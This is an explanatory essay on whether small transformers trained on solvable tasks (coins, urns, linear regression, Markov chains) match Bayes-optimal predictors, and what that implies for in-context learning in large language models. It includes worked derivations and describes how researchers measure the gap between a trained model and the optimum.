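# Do small solvable models of in-context learning show whether large language models predict Bayes-optimally?

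## The question and the ideas it rests on

In-context learning is an improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from examples in its prompt, while the model's weights stay the same. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt "dog → chien, house → maison, bread →", a model will very probably continue with "pain". The two translated pairs lead it to put most of its probability on a French word by changing only its input.

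Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named in-context learning and measured it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt, and 71.2% with as many examples as the prompt would hold. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

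A Bayesian description covers both possibilities. If training leaves the network with something equivalent to a list of possible tasks and a weight for each, the examples in a prompt shift the weights, and the prediction is an average over the tasks that remain plausible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as amortised inference. The network learns an inference rule once, during training, and applies it to every new prompt without working through Bayes' rule each time.

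Nobody can compute how much a real model's weights should shift for ordinary text, so it is hard to check whether they shift by the right amount. Researchers have therefore trained small models on artificial tasks, such as predicting tosses of a biased coin, for which they can calculate the best possible forecast. Some of these models come very close to it. The question is what, if anything, this implies about large language models.

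### One coin

A coin lands on one with probability $\theta$ and on zero otherwise. The bias $\theta$ is the *latent task*, the hidden quantity that generates the sequence of tosses. The *prior* is the probability distribution over latent tasks before any tosses. Here it is uniform, so every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use this set-up in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, with 32 tosses that give 5 ones and 27 zeros.

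A coin of bias $\theta$ produces that particular sequence with probability $\theta^5(1-\theta)^{27}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and rescales the result so that it integrates to one:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\theta^5(1-\theta)^{27}}{\int_0^1 u^5(1-u)^{27}\,du}.$$

This is the *posterior*, the distribution over latent tasks given the tosses so far. Here it is Beta(6, 28). A Beta($a$, $b$) distribution has density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each toss that gives 1 adds 1 to $a$, while each toss that gives 0 adds 1 to $b$.

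To forecast the next toss, average the candidate biases, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$P(\text{next} = 1 \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 \theta\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta = \frac{6}{34} \approx 0.18.$$

That average is called the *posterior predictive*. It is slightly closer to one half than the raw frequency of 5/32 (about 0.16), because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra tosses, one of each kind.

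The posterior and the posterior predictive are easy to confuse. The posterior here is a curve centred near 0.18 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, while the posterior predictive is a single number, the forecast. Ten times as much data in the same proportions (50 ones and 270 zeros) would move the forecast only to 0.16 but would narrow the curve to a third of its width. So a researcher who looks only at forecasts learns little about the posterior.

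### Why minimising log loss leads to the posterior predictive

A network can be trained to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, the researcher draws a new bias from the prior, tosses a coin with that bias, and gives the network the tosses but never the bias. At each position the network outputs a probability for the next toss, and its log loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a confident wrong forecast gives a loss of many bits.

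Write $h$ for the tosses so far, $p(x \mid h)$ for the frequency with which $x$ follows $h$ across all the sequences the process can generate, and $q(x \mid h)$ for the network's forecast. The expected loss after $h$ splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log_2 q(x \mid h) = H\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ depends on the data alone, so no choice of $q$ can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the forecast is from the true frequencies; it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The best forecast after $h$ is therefore $p(x \mid h)$ itself. And since the bias varies from one sequence to the next, that frequency is an average over biases:

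$$p(x \mid h) = \int P(x \mid \theta, h)\, p(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta,$$

which is the posterior predictive again.

Among the training sequences whose first 32 tosses contain exactly 5 ones, some came from coins with bias 0.1, many from coins near 0.15 or 0.2, and a few from coins with bias 0.3. Across all these sequences, the thirty-third toss is a one in 6 cases out of 34 in the long run. The network only has to fit this frequency, which already reflects Bayes' rule because of how the sequences were sampled. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls such data "Bayes-filtered".

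The paper by Ortega and colleagues is the usual reference for this argument as applied to trained networks. Meta-learning means training a system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. They showed that a network with memory, if it minimises log loss over such a mixture of tasks, approximates the posterior predictive with its weights fixed. The underlying mathematical fact, that cross-entropy is lowest at the true distribution, is older. They state that their result requires an architecture that can implement the minimiser, a large training sample, and optimisation that reaches the minimum.

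Real training guarantees none of these. Aswadi and colleagues note that a trained transformer (the type of network behind current language models) only approximates the ideal.

There is a further gap that I think deserves more attention than it usually gets.

Expected loss weights each history by how often it occurs in training, so poor forecasts after rare histories add almost nothing to a network's loss, and those after histories that never occur add nothing. Its forecasts after such histories depend on how the architecture happens to generalise. Ortega and colleagues note this for sequences longer than any in training.

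Even after common histories, the penalty for departing from the Bayes-optimal forecast can be tiny. A predictor that forecasts the raw frequency, 5/32, instead of the optimal 6/34 loses about 0.002 bits on the next toss. But after a single toss that came up one, the same rule gives a second one probability 1. A zero follows a third of the time, so the rule's expected loss is infinite. For a coin, using the right prior rather than ignoring it matters mostly in the first few tosses.

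### Exchangeable data

The coin forecast used only the counts of ones and zeros because the tosses are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its items. Under the uniform prior, for example, the sequence one, one, zero has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence one, zero, one has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The tosses are still not independent, because a run of ones raises the forecast probability of another one.

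Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the practical example of a drug trial with 100 patients, designed so that the order in which doctors observe the patients carries no information about the outcomes. A forecaster whose prediction depended on the order of the records would be making a mistake.

De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had first drawn a hidden distribution at random and then drawn every item independently from it. For coin tosses, the hidden distribution is the coin's bias. So anyone who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant, however long the sequence runs, is committed to forecasting as though the coin had an unknown bias with a prior over it.

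The sequence must be infinite because a finite exchangeable sequence is not always a mixture of biased coins. For example, suppose two tosses always come out opposite, with either order equally likely. The pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of biased coins produces it, since any such mixture sometimes gives two matching tosses.

For trained models, de Finetti's theorem is useful in the reverse direction. A model's next-token forecasts, multiplied together, assign a probability to every sequence. If those probabilities are exchangeable at every length, the forecasts are the posterior predictive for *some* prior, even if nobody specified it. Falck and colleagues build on this equivalence and on a weaker consequence of it, the martingale property (a forecast should not change on average after the model conditions on data it generated itself). But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this prior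 is the one the data came from, so a model could be coherent in this sense and still forecast badly.

Most text is not exchangeable, because shuffling the words of a sentence usually changes its probability. Order also matters in some artificial tasks, such as predicting a Markov chain, where the next symbol depends on the current one. Markov chains have a weaker symmetry. Two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same symbol and contain the same number of each transition. Aswadi and colleagues use a corresponding theorem, in which an unknown table of transition probabilities replaces the unknown bias.

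### Optimal for which prior?

The *Bayes-optimal predictor* is the posterior predictive distribution for a stated prior and data-generating process. No predictor with the same information has lower expected loss on data from that process. Changing the prior changes the optimal predictor.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares two priors for a coin's bias. One is uniform, and the other allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, each with probability one half. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the two-bias prior gives the next flip an almost exactly 0.20 probability of being a one, while the uniform prior gives 0.18. Each forecast is optimal for its own prior. When the coin's bias is in fact 0.2 or 0.8, the total loss over 256 predictions is about 2.29 bits lower with the two-bias prior than with the uniform one.

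When the two-bias predictor is applied to a fair coin, its forecast never settles at 0.5. Its posterior odds for 0.8 against 0.2 are $4^d$, where $d$ is the number of ones minus the number of zeros. A lead of three ones moves the forecast to 0.79, and a lead of three zeros moves it to 0.21. As the lead changes, the forecast swings between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, and its long-run excess log loss is about 0.32 bits per toss. More data does not help, because the prior gives the true bias no probability.

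Feder and Urbanke produced a failure of this kind in a trained transformer. Each of the 64 symbols in their training sequences stood for a pair of states from two independent Markov chains, and the code from pairs to symbols was fixed. At test time they shuffled the code. In one setting, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training process still had a loss 2.30 bits per token higher, after 1,024 tokens, than a predictor with the true transition probabilities. The transformer matched the Bayes-optimal predictor closely enough to fail in the same way, with a loss 2.31 bits higher.

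Prompts in ordinary language raise the same issue. Consider "lion → lion, table → table, dog →". The rule might be to copy the word, which gives "dog", or to translate it into French, which gives "chien". Both rules fit the two examples perfectly, so the examples don't change their relative odds under the prior. In a numerical example from Ortega and colleagues, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 continues with 5 under the obvious rule and with 29 under a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the first four terms just as well. Most people find 29 absurd, but the four numbers don't rule it out. Zhao points out that any finite prompt is compatible with many rules, so an answer always depends on an implicit prior from training as well as on the prompt.

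### Three claims

Discussions of whether in-context learning "is Bayesian" often run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. A small model trained on an artificial task matches the Bayes-optimal predictor for that task.
2. A large language model, given that kind of data in a prompt, matches a reference predictor (a Bayes-optimal predictor that a researcher has computed for comparison).
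3. A large language model is Bayes-optimal on realistic tasks, relative to its training text.

For small models, the researcher chooses the prior and generates the training data from it, so the optimum is not in dispute. The log-loss argument implies that a model will match this optimum under ideal conditions. The experiments test whether a given architecture reaches it with a given amount of training, and they can measure any remaining gap. Feder and Urbanke report gaps below 0.01 bits per token for their largest models.

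By contrast, a large language model reading coin tosses in a prompt was not trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. Suppose it sees 5 ones and 27 zeros and forecasts 0.30. That forecast is clearly wrong under a uniform prior. But a Beta(12, 12) prior, which favours biases near one half, gives 17/56, or 0.30, and a model that has read a great deal about fair coins might reasonably have a similar prior. From the mismatch alone, we cannot tell whether the model updates badly or updates correctly from another prior. A match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only one narrow kind of data that makes up very little of what the model read.

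On realistic tasks, the process is whatever produced the training text, and the latent tasks would be things like topic, genre, author and format. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that language models implicitly infer hidden variables of this sort. *TabMosaic* (2026) summarises this reading as averaging over the latent task without inferring it explicitly. Nobody can write down the prior, so nobody can compute the optimum directly. The log-loss argument also applies most naturally to a base model, which is trained only to predict text, because later training to follow instructions or to reason has other objectives.

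A model that predicted text Bayes-optimally could still give false answers. If most documents that open with a certain question go on to repeat a popular mistake, the Bayes-optimal prediction assigns most of the probability to that mistake.

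## Choosing a task and computing its best predictor

Computing the best predictor for a task requires a prior over latent tasks, a rule for how each latent task generates data, and a way to average the forecasts over the posterior. The prior and the rule are easy to write down, but the average is often intractable, which limits the choice of tasks. Aswadi and colleagues describe three families of tasks that recur in this literature: urns, linear regression and Markov chains.

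Each family has two versions. In the unrestricted version, the researcher draws a new latent task from the full distribution for every training sequence. In the restricted version, they draw $M$ latent tasks before training and generate every training sequence from one of these. $M$ is the *task diversity* of the training data. The tosses or data points are new in each sequence, even when the task repeats.

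This gives two reference predictors. The *generalising predictor* uses the full distribution of tasks as its prior. The *memorising predictor* gives each of the $M$ training tasks prior probability $1/M$ and everything else probability zero, which makes it the optimal predictor for the restricted training data. If $L_m(h)$ is the probability that task $\theta_m$ generates the history $h$, then its forecast is

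$$P_{\text{mem}}(x \mid h) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{L_m(h)}{\sum_{j} L_j(h)}\, P(x \mid \theta_m, h).$$

This formula holds in every family. The generalising predictor replaces the sum with an integral, and the method for solving it differs between families.

### Coins and urns

For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, a particular sequence with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros, $n$ tosses in all, has probability

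$$Q(h) = \int_0^1 \theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}\,d\theta = \frac{n_1!\,n_0!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The forecast is the probability of the sequence with a one added at the end, divided by the probability of the sequence itself. Most of the factorials cancel, which leaves $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. The same division works for any source, so a researcher who can compute the probability of a whole sequence can also compute every forecast. For the coin that can only have bias 0.2 or 0.8, the best predictor is the memorising predictor with $M = 2$.

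The urn task extends the coin task to more than two outcomes. The latent task is a list of $K$ colour proportions, and the usual prior is uniform over all lists that sum to one. If colour $a$ has come up $n_a$ times in $n$ draws, its forecast probability is $(n_a+1)/(n+K)$. Aswadi and colleagues use 12 colours. After 16 draws of which 5 were red, the best forecast for red is 6/28, or 0.21, while the raw frequency is 0.31. The prior counts for as much as 12 extra draws, compared with two for the coin, so an urn makes it easier to see whether a model has learned the prior.

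Because both families are exchangeable, a model that cannot use order at all could still be optimal on them.

### Linear regression

In linear regression the model predicts a number. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), the latent task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each input $x$ is a random vector of the same length, and the target is $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The prompt holds up to 16 input-target pairs that share the same $w$, and the model predicts each target from the pairs before it. Training minimises squared error instead of log loss.

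Squared error splits in much the same way as log loss. For any guess $g$ at the value of $w^\top x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x - g)^2 \mid \text{data}\big] = \operatorname{Var}(w^\top x \mid \text{data}) + \big(\mathbb{E}[w^\top x \mid \text{data}] - g\big)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the guess, so the best guess is the one that makes the squared term zero, which is $\hat{w}^\top x$, where $\hat{w}$ is the posterior mean of $w$. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) calls the average of the squared term the Bayes gap. It measures how far a trained model is from the optimum. The variance is the error that even the best model would have.

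To find the posterior mean, start with the likelihood. Under task $w$, each residual $y_i - w^\top x_i$ is a draw of Gaussian noise, so the likelihood of all the examples is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2\Big).$$

Suppose the prior contains only the $M$ training vectors, each equally likely. The posterior probability of each vector is then its share of the total likelihood, and the posterior mean is a weighted average:

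$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_j^\top x_i)^2\big)}\; w_m.$$

Now suppose instead that each entry of $w$ has a standard normal prior. This multiplies the likelihood by $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2)$. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. The log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

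$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert \mathbf{y} - Xw\rVert^2 - \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)\,w = X^\top \mathbf{y}$, and therefore

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Here the noise variance determines the size of the penalty.

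**A case with two training tasks.** Let $w$ be a single number, let the training tasks be $w = +1$ and $w = -1$, and keep the noise variance at 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. The prompt holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. That target is one standard deviation below what $w = +1$ predicts and three above what $w = -1$ predicts. The likelihood ratio is $e^{(9-1)/2} = e^4$, or about 55 to 1. So $w = +1$ has posterior probability 0.982, and

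$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = 0.982 \times 1 + 0.018 \times (-1) \approx 0.96.$$

The generalising predictor treats 0.5 as a noisy reading of an unknown slope and shrinks it towards zero, giving $\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40$. No training task has a slope near 0.5, so the memorising predictor treats 0.5 as a noisy reading of 1.

If the true slope is 0.5, the two estimates remain different even with more examples. After ten examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the generalising estimate is $5/10.25$, or 0.49, while the memorising estimate is 1 to many decimal places. If the true slope is 1, both estimates approach 1. So with many examples, only tasks from outside the training set distinguish the two predictors.

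Regression is attractive as a test mainly because both predictors have exact formulas and give clearly different answers when $M$ is small. As $M$ grows, the training vectors fill the space of possible tasks and the memorising predictor approaches ridge regression, so the two become harder to tell apart. Experiments are needed to find out which one a trained model follows.

A model that outputs a single number gives only the mean of its predictive distribution. In a two-dimensional example, Aswadi and colleagues compare a Gaussian prior with a prior that puts much of its weight on coefficients at or near zero. After the single observation $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 1$, both posteriors have mean $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the mean prediction for the new input $(1, -1)$ is 0 under both priors. But the distribution of the new target has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other, so comparing point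 predictions at that input cannot distinguish the priors. Aswadi and colleagues therefore divide the range of $y$ into 256 bins and train with log loss, so that the model outputs a full distribution.

### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the latent task is a table of transition probabilities. The row for symbol $a$ lists the probability that each symbol follows $a$. The usual prior draws each row independently and uniformly from all lists of $K$ probabilities that sum to one.

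The probability of a sequence, given the table, is a product of transition probabilities. Grouping the factors by row gives one product for each row, and since the prior also treats the rows as independent, each row has its own posterior. Suppose symbol $a$ has occurred $k$ times with a successor, and $b$ was the successor $m_b$ times. Integrating over the row gives the probability of those successors in their particular order:

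$$\int \prod_b p_b^{m_b}\,dp = \frac{(K-1)!\,\prod_b m_b!}{(k+K-1)!},$$

where $dp$ stands for the uniform prior. Dividing the same expression with one more $b$ by this one gives the forecast:

$$P(\text{next} = b \mid \text{current} = a) = \frac{m_b+1}{k+K}.$$

This is the add-one rule. It is the urn formula again, applied only to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

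In the two-symbol sequence A B A B A A B A, the current symbol is A, which has occurred four times before, followed by B three times and by A once. The forecast probability that B comes next is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 4/6$, or about 0.67. A predictor that treated the same sequence as coin tosses would count three Bs in eight symbols and forecast $(3+1)/(8+2) = 0.40$. Unlike an urn task, a Markov chain therefore tests whether a model conditions on the current symbol.

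As with the coin, the prior matters less as the counts grow. If B has followed 300 of 400 As, the add-one rule and the raw frequency differ by about 0.001. Because the rows are independent, knowing what follows A doesn't help predict what follows B. A model could therefore be optimal on this family without combining evidence from different contexts.

The memorising version works as before. The researcher fixes $M$ transition tables, and the likelihood $L_m(h)$ is the product of the transition probabilities that table $m$ assigns to the sequence.

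### Mixtures of families

A researcher can also leave the model uncertain about the kind of task. Wakayama and Suzuki study regression prompts in which the generating process first picks a task type, then a function of that type, then the examples. One type might be straight lines and another weighted sums of fixed curves. If $\pi_i$ is the posterior probability of type $i$ given the examples, the best prediction is

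$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{data}, \text{type } i].$$

So each type contributes its own best prediction, weighted by how well that type explains the examples.

For sequences of symbols, Feder and Urbanke write the weights in terms of log loss. If all families have equal prior probability, the weight of family $f$ is proportional to $2^{-\mathcal{L}_f}$, where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the total log loss so far, in bits, of that family's best predictor.

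The sequence A B A B A A B A gives a small example. Suppose it came either from a coin or from a two-symbol Markov chain, with equal prior probability and the uniform priors above. The coin family gives the sequence probability $5!\,3!/9! = 1/504$, a total loss of 8.98 bits. The Markov family gives it $1/2$ for the first symbol, $1/20$ for the transitions out of A and $1/4$ for those out of B, which multiply to $1/160$, a loss of 7.32 bits. The Markov family therefore has posterior probability $504/664$, or 0.76. The forecast for B is

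$$0.76 \times 0.67 + 0.24 \times 0.40 \approx 0.60.$$

Not knowing the family adds little to the prediction loss. The mixture gives any sequence at least half the probability that either family gives it, so its total log loss is at most one bit more than the better family's, however long the sequence is. For the three equally likely families that Feder and Urbanke combine, the limit is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

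How fast the uncertainty disappears depends on the families. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, in their setting, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples. It cannot fall that fast when one family contains the other. For example, a coin is a Markov chain whose transition matrix has identical rows, so on coin tosses the Markov family falls behind by only about half a bit each time the sequence doubles in length. Two of Feder and Urbanke's families overlap so much that some doubt remains however long the sequence is, so a model would be wrong to become certain of either one.

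A mixture of families tests whether a model can choose between methods as well as apply one. A model that weighs two candidate predictors and a model that applies some third rule could both forecast 0.60 for the same sequence. To distinguish them, the researcher has to compare forecasts across many sequences, especially those where the evidence for the families is nearly balanced.

### Sources with shared hidden parameters

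Feder and Urbanke designed their sources so that observations in one context help predict symbols in another. In their shared-base source, the 64 rows of a transition table all derive from one hidden base distribution over symbols. For each sequence, this base is a Zipf distribution, in which the $r$-th most common symbol has probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. They draw $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and assign the ranks to symbols at random. They then make each row by multiplying the base by a random vector and rescaling. A hidden depth from 0 to 8, shared by all rows, sets how far the rows depart from the base, and at depth 0 every row equals the base.

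Write $s$ for the shared hidden parameters: $\alpha$, the ranks and the depth. The probability of a sequence is

$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[q_s(x_1)\prod_a Z_a(s)\Big],$$

where $q_s$ is the base distribution and $Z_a(s)$ is the probability of all the transitions out of symbol $a$, given $s$. The average over $s$ stands outside the product because the same $s$ has to explain every row. With independent rows, the averaging could be done one row at a time.

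For example, suppose a two-symbol sequence begins A A A A B. B has just appeared for the first time, so there are no observations of what follows it. If the rows have independent uniform priors, the probability that A comes next is exactly 1/2. If all rows are identical, with a uniform prior on the common row, the sequence is equivalent to five tosses of one coin of unknown bias, and the probability is $(4+1)/(5+2)$, or about 0.71. A model's forecast here shows whether it uses evidence from other contexts.

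Feder and Urbanke's product source has a different kind of shared structure. Each symbol stands for a pair of states from two independent Markov chains. Two eight-state chains give 64 symbols but only 112 free transition probabilities to learn, compared with 4,032 for an ordinary 64-symbol chain. When the code from pairs to symbols is fixed, the model can learn it during training. In a harder version with 16 symbols, made from a two-state and an eight-state chain, Feder and Urbanke draw a new code for every sequence, so the model has to work out from the sequence which symbols belong together.

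For any one candidate code, the best forecast is easy. Decode the sequence into its two chains, apply the add-one rule to each, and multiply the two forecasts. The Bayes-optimal predictor then averages over all the codes, each weighted by the probability it gives to the sequence. Renaming the states within a chain changes nothing, which leaves

$$\frac{16!}{2!\,8!} = 259{,}459{,}200$$

distinct codes. Feder and Urbanke sum over all of them. By the same argument as for mixtures, not knowing the code can cost at most $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200$, or about 27.95 bits in total. The average cost over 1,024 predictions was 27.50 bits, so the predictor pays nearly the whole limit.

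They point out that no network could enumerate so many codes. A transformer that matched these forecasts would have to compute them another way, so a match on this source is evidence about the model's outputs but doesn't show how the model computes them.

### When there is no formula

For the hidden code, the sum is long but exact. Other sources need numerical approximation. At depths above one, the rows of the shared-base source have no simple formula like the add-one rule. Each row is a list of random weights divided by their sum $S$, so the probability of $k$ transitions contains a factor $1/S^k$ that ties all 64 weights together. Feder and Urbanke replace it using the identity

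$$\frac{1}{S^k} = \frac{1}{(k-1)!}\int_0^\infty u^{k-1}e^{-uS}\,du.$$

Since $S$ is a sum, $e^{-uS}$ is a product with one factor per symbol, and each factor can be averaged separately. An average over 64 random weights then becomes a single integral over $u$, which a computer can evaluate on a grid.

The hidden ranks are harder to handle because there are $64!$ ways to assign them, about $10^{89}$, which is too many to sum over for long sequences. Feder and Urbanke instead use a random walk over the assignments to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability.

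An approximate reference also needs to be checked. They compared the grid results with the exact formulas for depths 0 and 1. In 198 tests, widening the range of integration and halving the grid spacing changed the log probabilities by less than $10^{-11}$ bits. For the sampled references, they ran each calculation twice with different random seeds. The largest numerical error they accepted in an average was 0.0023 bits, which is small but not negligible when the gaps of interest are below 0.01 bits.

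A serious error in the reference shows up as a trained model beating the supposed optimum, which should be impossible. If the margin exceeds sampling noise, the reference is wrong, the test data came from a different process, or the model had information it should not have had.

This check works only when the test tasks come from the full prior. For the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the Bayes-optimal forecast on the first toss is 1/2, with a loss of one bit. A predictor that always forecasts 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.72 bits if the bias is 0.2, so it would beat the optimum in a test that used only such coins. On coins with bias 0.8 its expected loss is 1.92 bits, so its average over the prior is 1.32 bits. Feder and Urbanke fix some parameters in many of their tests, so a negative gap in those tests does not indicate a mistake.

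Small errors in the reference are more troublesome because they make the model look closer to optimal than it is. Any wrong reference has a higher expected loss than the true optimum. If a model is 0.005 bits above the optimum and the reference is 0.003 bits above it, the researcher measures a gap of only 0.002 bits. One way to catch such an error is to also compute the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's forecasts from the reference's. When the test data come from the full prior, this equals the difference in loss if the reference is correct, but generally not otherwise.

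### Simple tasks and structured tasks

On a simple task, many rules come close to the optimum. The add-half rule, a standard choice in data compression, adds one half to each count instead of one. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, its expected loss on the next toss is less than 0.001 bits above the optimum, so a trained model with a small remaining error could be following either rule.

Candidate predictors differ much more on structured tasks than in the coin example. For the source with a hidden code, Feder and Urbanke computed the expected loss of a predictor that ignores the pairing and applies the add-one rule to the 16 symbols directly. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 0.124 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knows the true transition probabilities, while the Bayes-optimal predictor's was 0.038 bits above. The difference of 0.086 bits is more than a hundred times the extra loss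 from using the add-half rule in the coin example. The gap also depends on how much structure the source has. In the shared-base source, when a symbol appears for the first time, a predictor that uses only symbol frequencies does almost as well as the optimum at low depth, but 0.21 bits worse at depth 8 after 64 symbols.

Structured sources make the best predictor harder to compute. Replacing the two-state chain with a three-state one would raise the number of symbols from 16 to 24 and the number of codes from 259 million to about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$. At a billion codes per second, summing over them once would take about 80 years. Structured sources are also harder for a model to learn, so a model that misses the optimum may just be too small or undertrained.

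Linear regression is a compromise, which probably explains part of its popularity. Ridge regression needs one small matrix inverse, and the memorising predictor needs a sum over $M$ vectors, so a researcher can compute both for millions of prompts.

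## Training a small model and measuring its distance from the optimum

Once researchers have a reference predictor, they train a network on sequences from the same source, freeze its weights, and compare its forecasts with the reference's on new sequences.

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences of 1,025 symbols (257 for coins), with new source parameters for each sequence. The training loss was the average log loss over all positions, so the same network learned to forecast after any number of symbols from one to 1,024. Each weight update used 64 new sequences, and many runs had 100,000 updates, or 6.4 million sequences. Since the parameters were new each time, memorising old sequences would not have helped.

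For the tests, they generated further sequences and recorded both predictors' forecasts at a range of lengths. They used the final weights of every run, so they could not select runs that happened to test well.

The model should be compared with the optimum at each length, because most positions in a long sequence are easy and an average over all of them hides most of the error. On the product source, where each symbol stands for a pair of states from two Markov chains, a two-layer transformer trained with a fixed code was up to 0.124 bits worse than the optimum after 32 symbols. After 1,024 symbols the difference was below 0.01 bits, and the average over all positions was about 0.007 bits.

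### Bits above the optimum

The *gap to the optimum* after $t$ items is the model's expected loss minus the reference predictor's. Write $p^*$ for the reference forecast and $q$ for the model's. When the test sequences come from the training process,

$$\text{gap}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p^*(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{q(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

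Take the coin with 5 ones and 27 zeros again. The best forecast is 6/34. If a network forecasts 0.16 instead, its extra expected loss on the next toss is

$$\tfrac{6}{34}\log_2\frac{6/34}{0.16} + \tfrac{28}{34}\log_2\frac{28/34}{0.84} \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}.$$

Noise can easily hide gaps this small. If a researcher scored the two forecasts on separate sets of actual tosses, each set would need about three million tosses for a difference of 0.0014 bits to be two standard errors above zero. If both forecasts were scored on the same tosses, about 8,400 would be enough, because most of the random variation cancels. Feder and Urbanke score both predictors on the same sequences. They also use the true transition probabilities to average over every possible next symbol, which removes the noise from drawing that symbol at random.

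Feder and Urbanke also measure *regret*, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source parameters. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor has some regret, since it has to learn the parameters from the sequence. The gap is the model's regret minus the Bayes-optimal predictor's. They measure regret as well because a model with a small gap can still have a large regret.

The same curves also show the distance as a delay. In one setting of the product source, the Bayes-optimal predictor's regret first fell to 0.1 bits at a tested length of 725 symbols, while the transformer's regret did so at 862.

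All these measures compare forecasts. A researcher who wants the posterior itself can train a network to output samples of the latent task. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues compared a transformer's samples with samples from slower, standard Bayesian methods. One of their measures uses a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of samples, where accuracy no better than guessing means that it detected no difference. The transformers often matched the standard methods or came close.

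### The first experiments

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on prediction and gambling tasks with known optimal solutions, and the networks behaved almost optimally. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained transformers on regression prompts and found errors close to those of least squares. The same year, Akyürek and colleagues compared such transformers with several algorithms. The algorithm that matched best depended on the number of layers and the noise in the data, and large networks came closest to the Bayesian predictor.

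Later experiments, including two from 2024 that Feder and Urbanke cite, used more varied tasks. Panwar and colleagues found that sufficiently capable transformers track the Bayes-optimal predictor for single families of functions and for mixtures of families, but depart from it on functions outside the training families. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) on sources where the number of past symbols that affect the next one varies with the context. Both reached the loss of context-tree weighting, a data-compression method that averages over many such sources.

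### Too many hypotheses to memorise

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses tasks with far too many hypotheses for the network to store, because matching the optimum would mean little if the network could have stored the answers.

In their first task, the hidden quantity is a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are 20!, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, possible pairings. The prompt reveals the hidden pairing one input-output pair at a time, and the model predicts the output for each new input. After 10 pairs, 10 outputs remain. The best forecast gives each a probability of 1/10, so its entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

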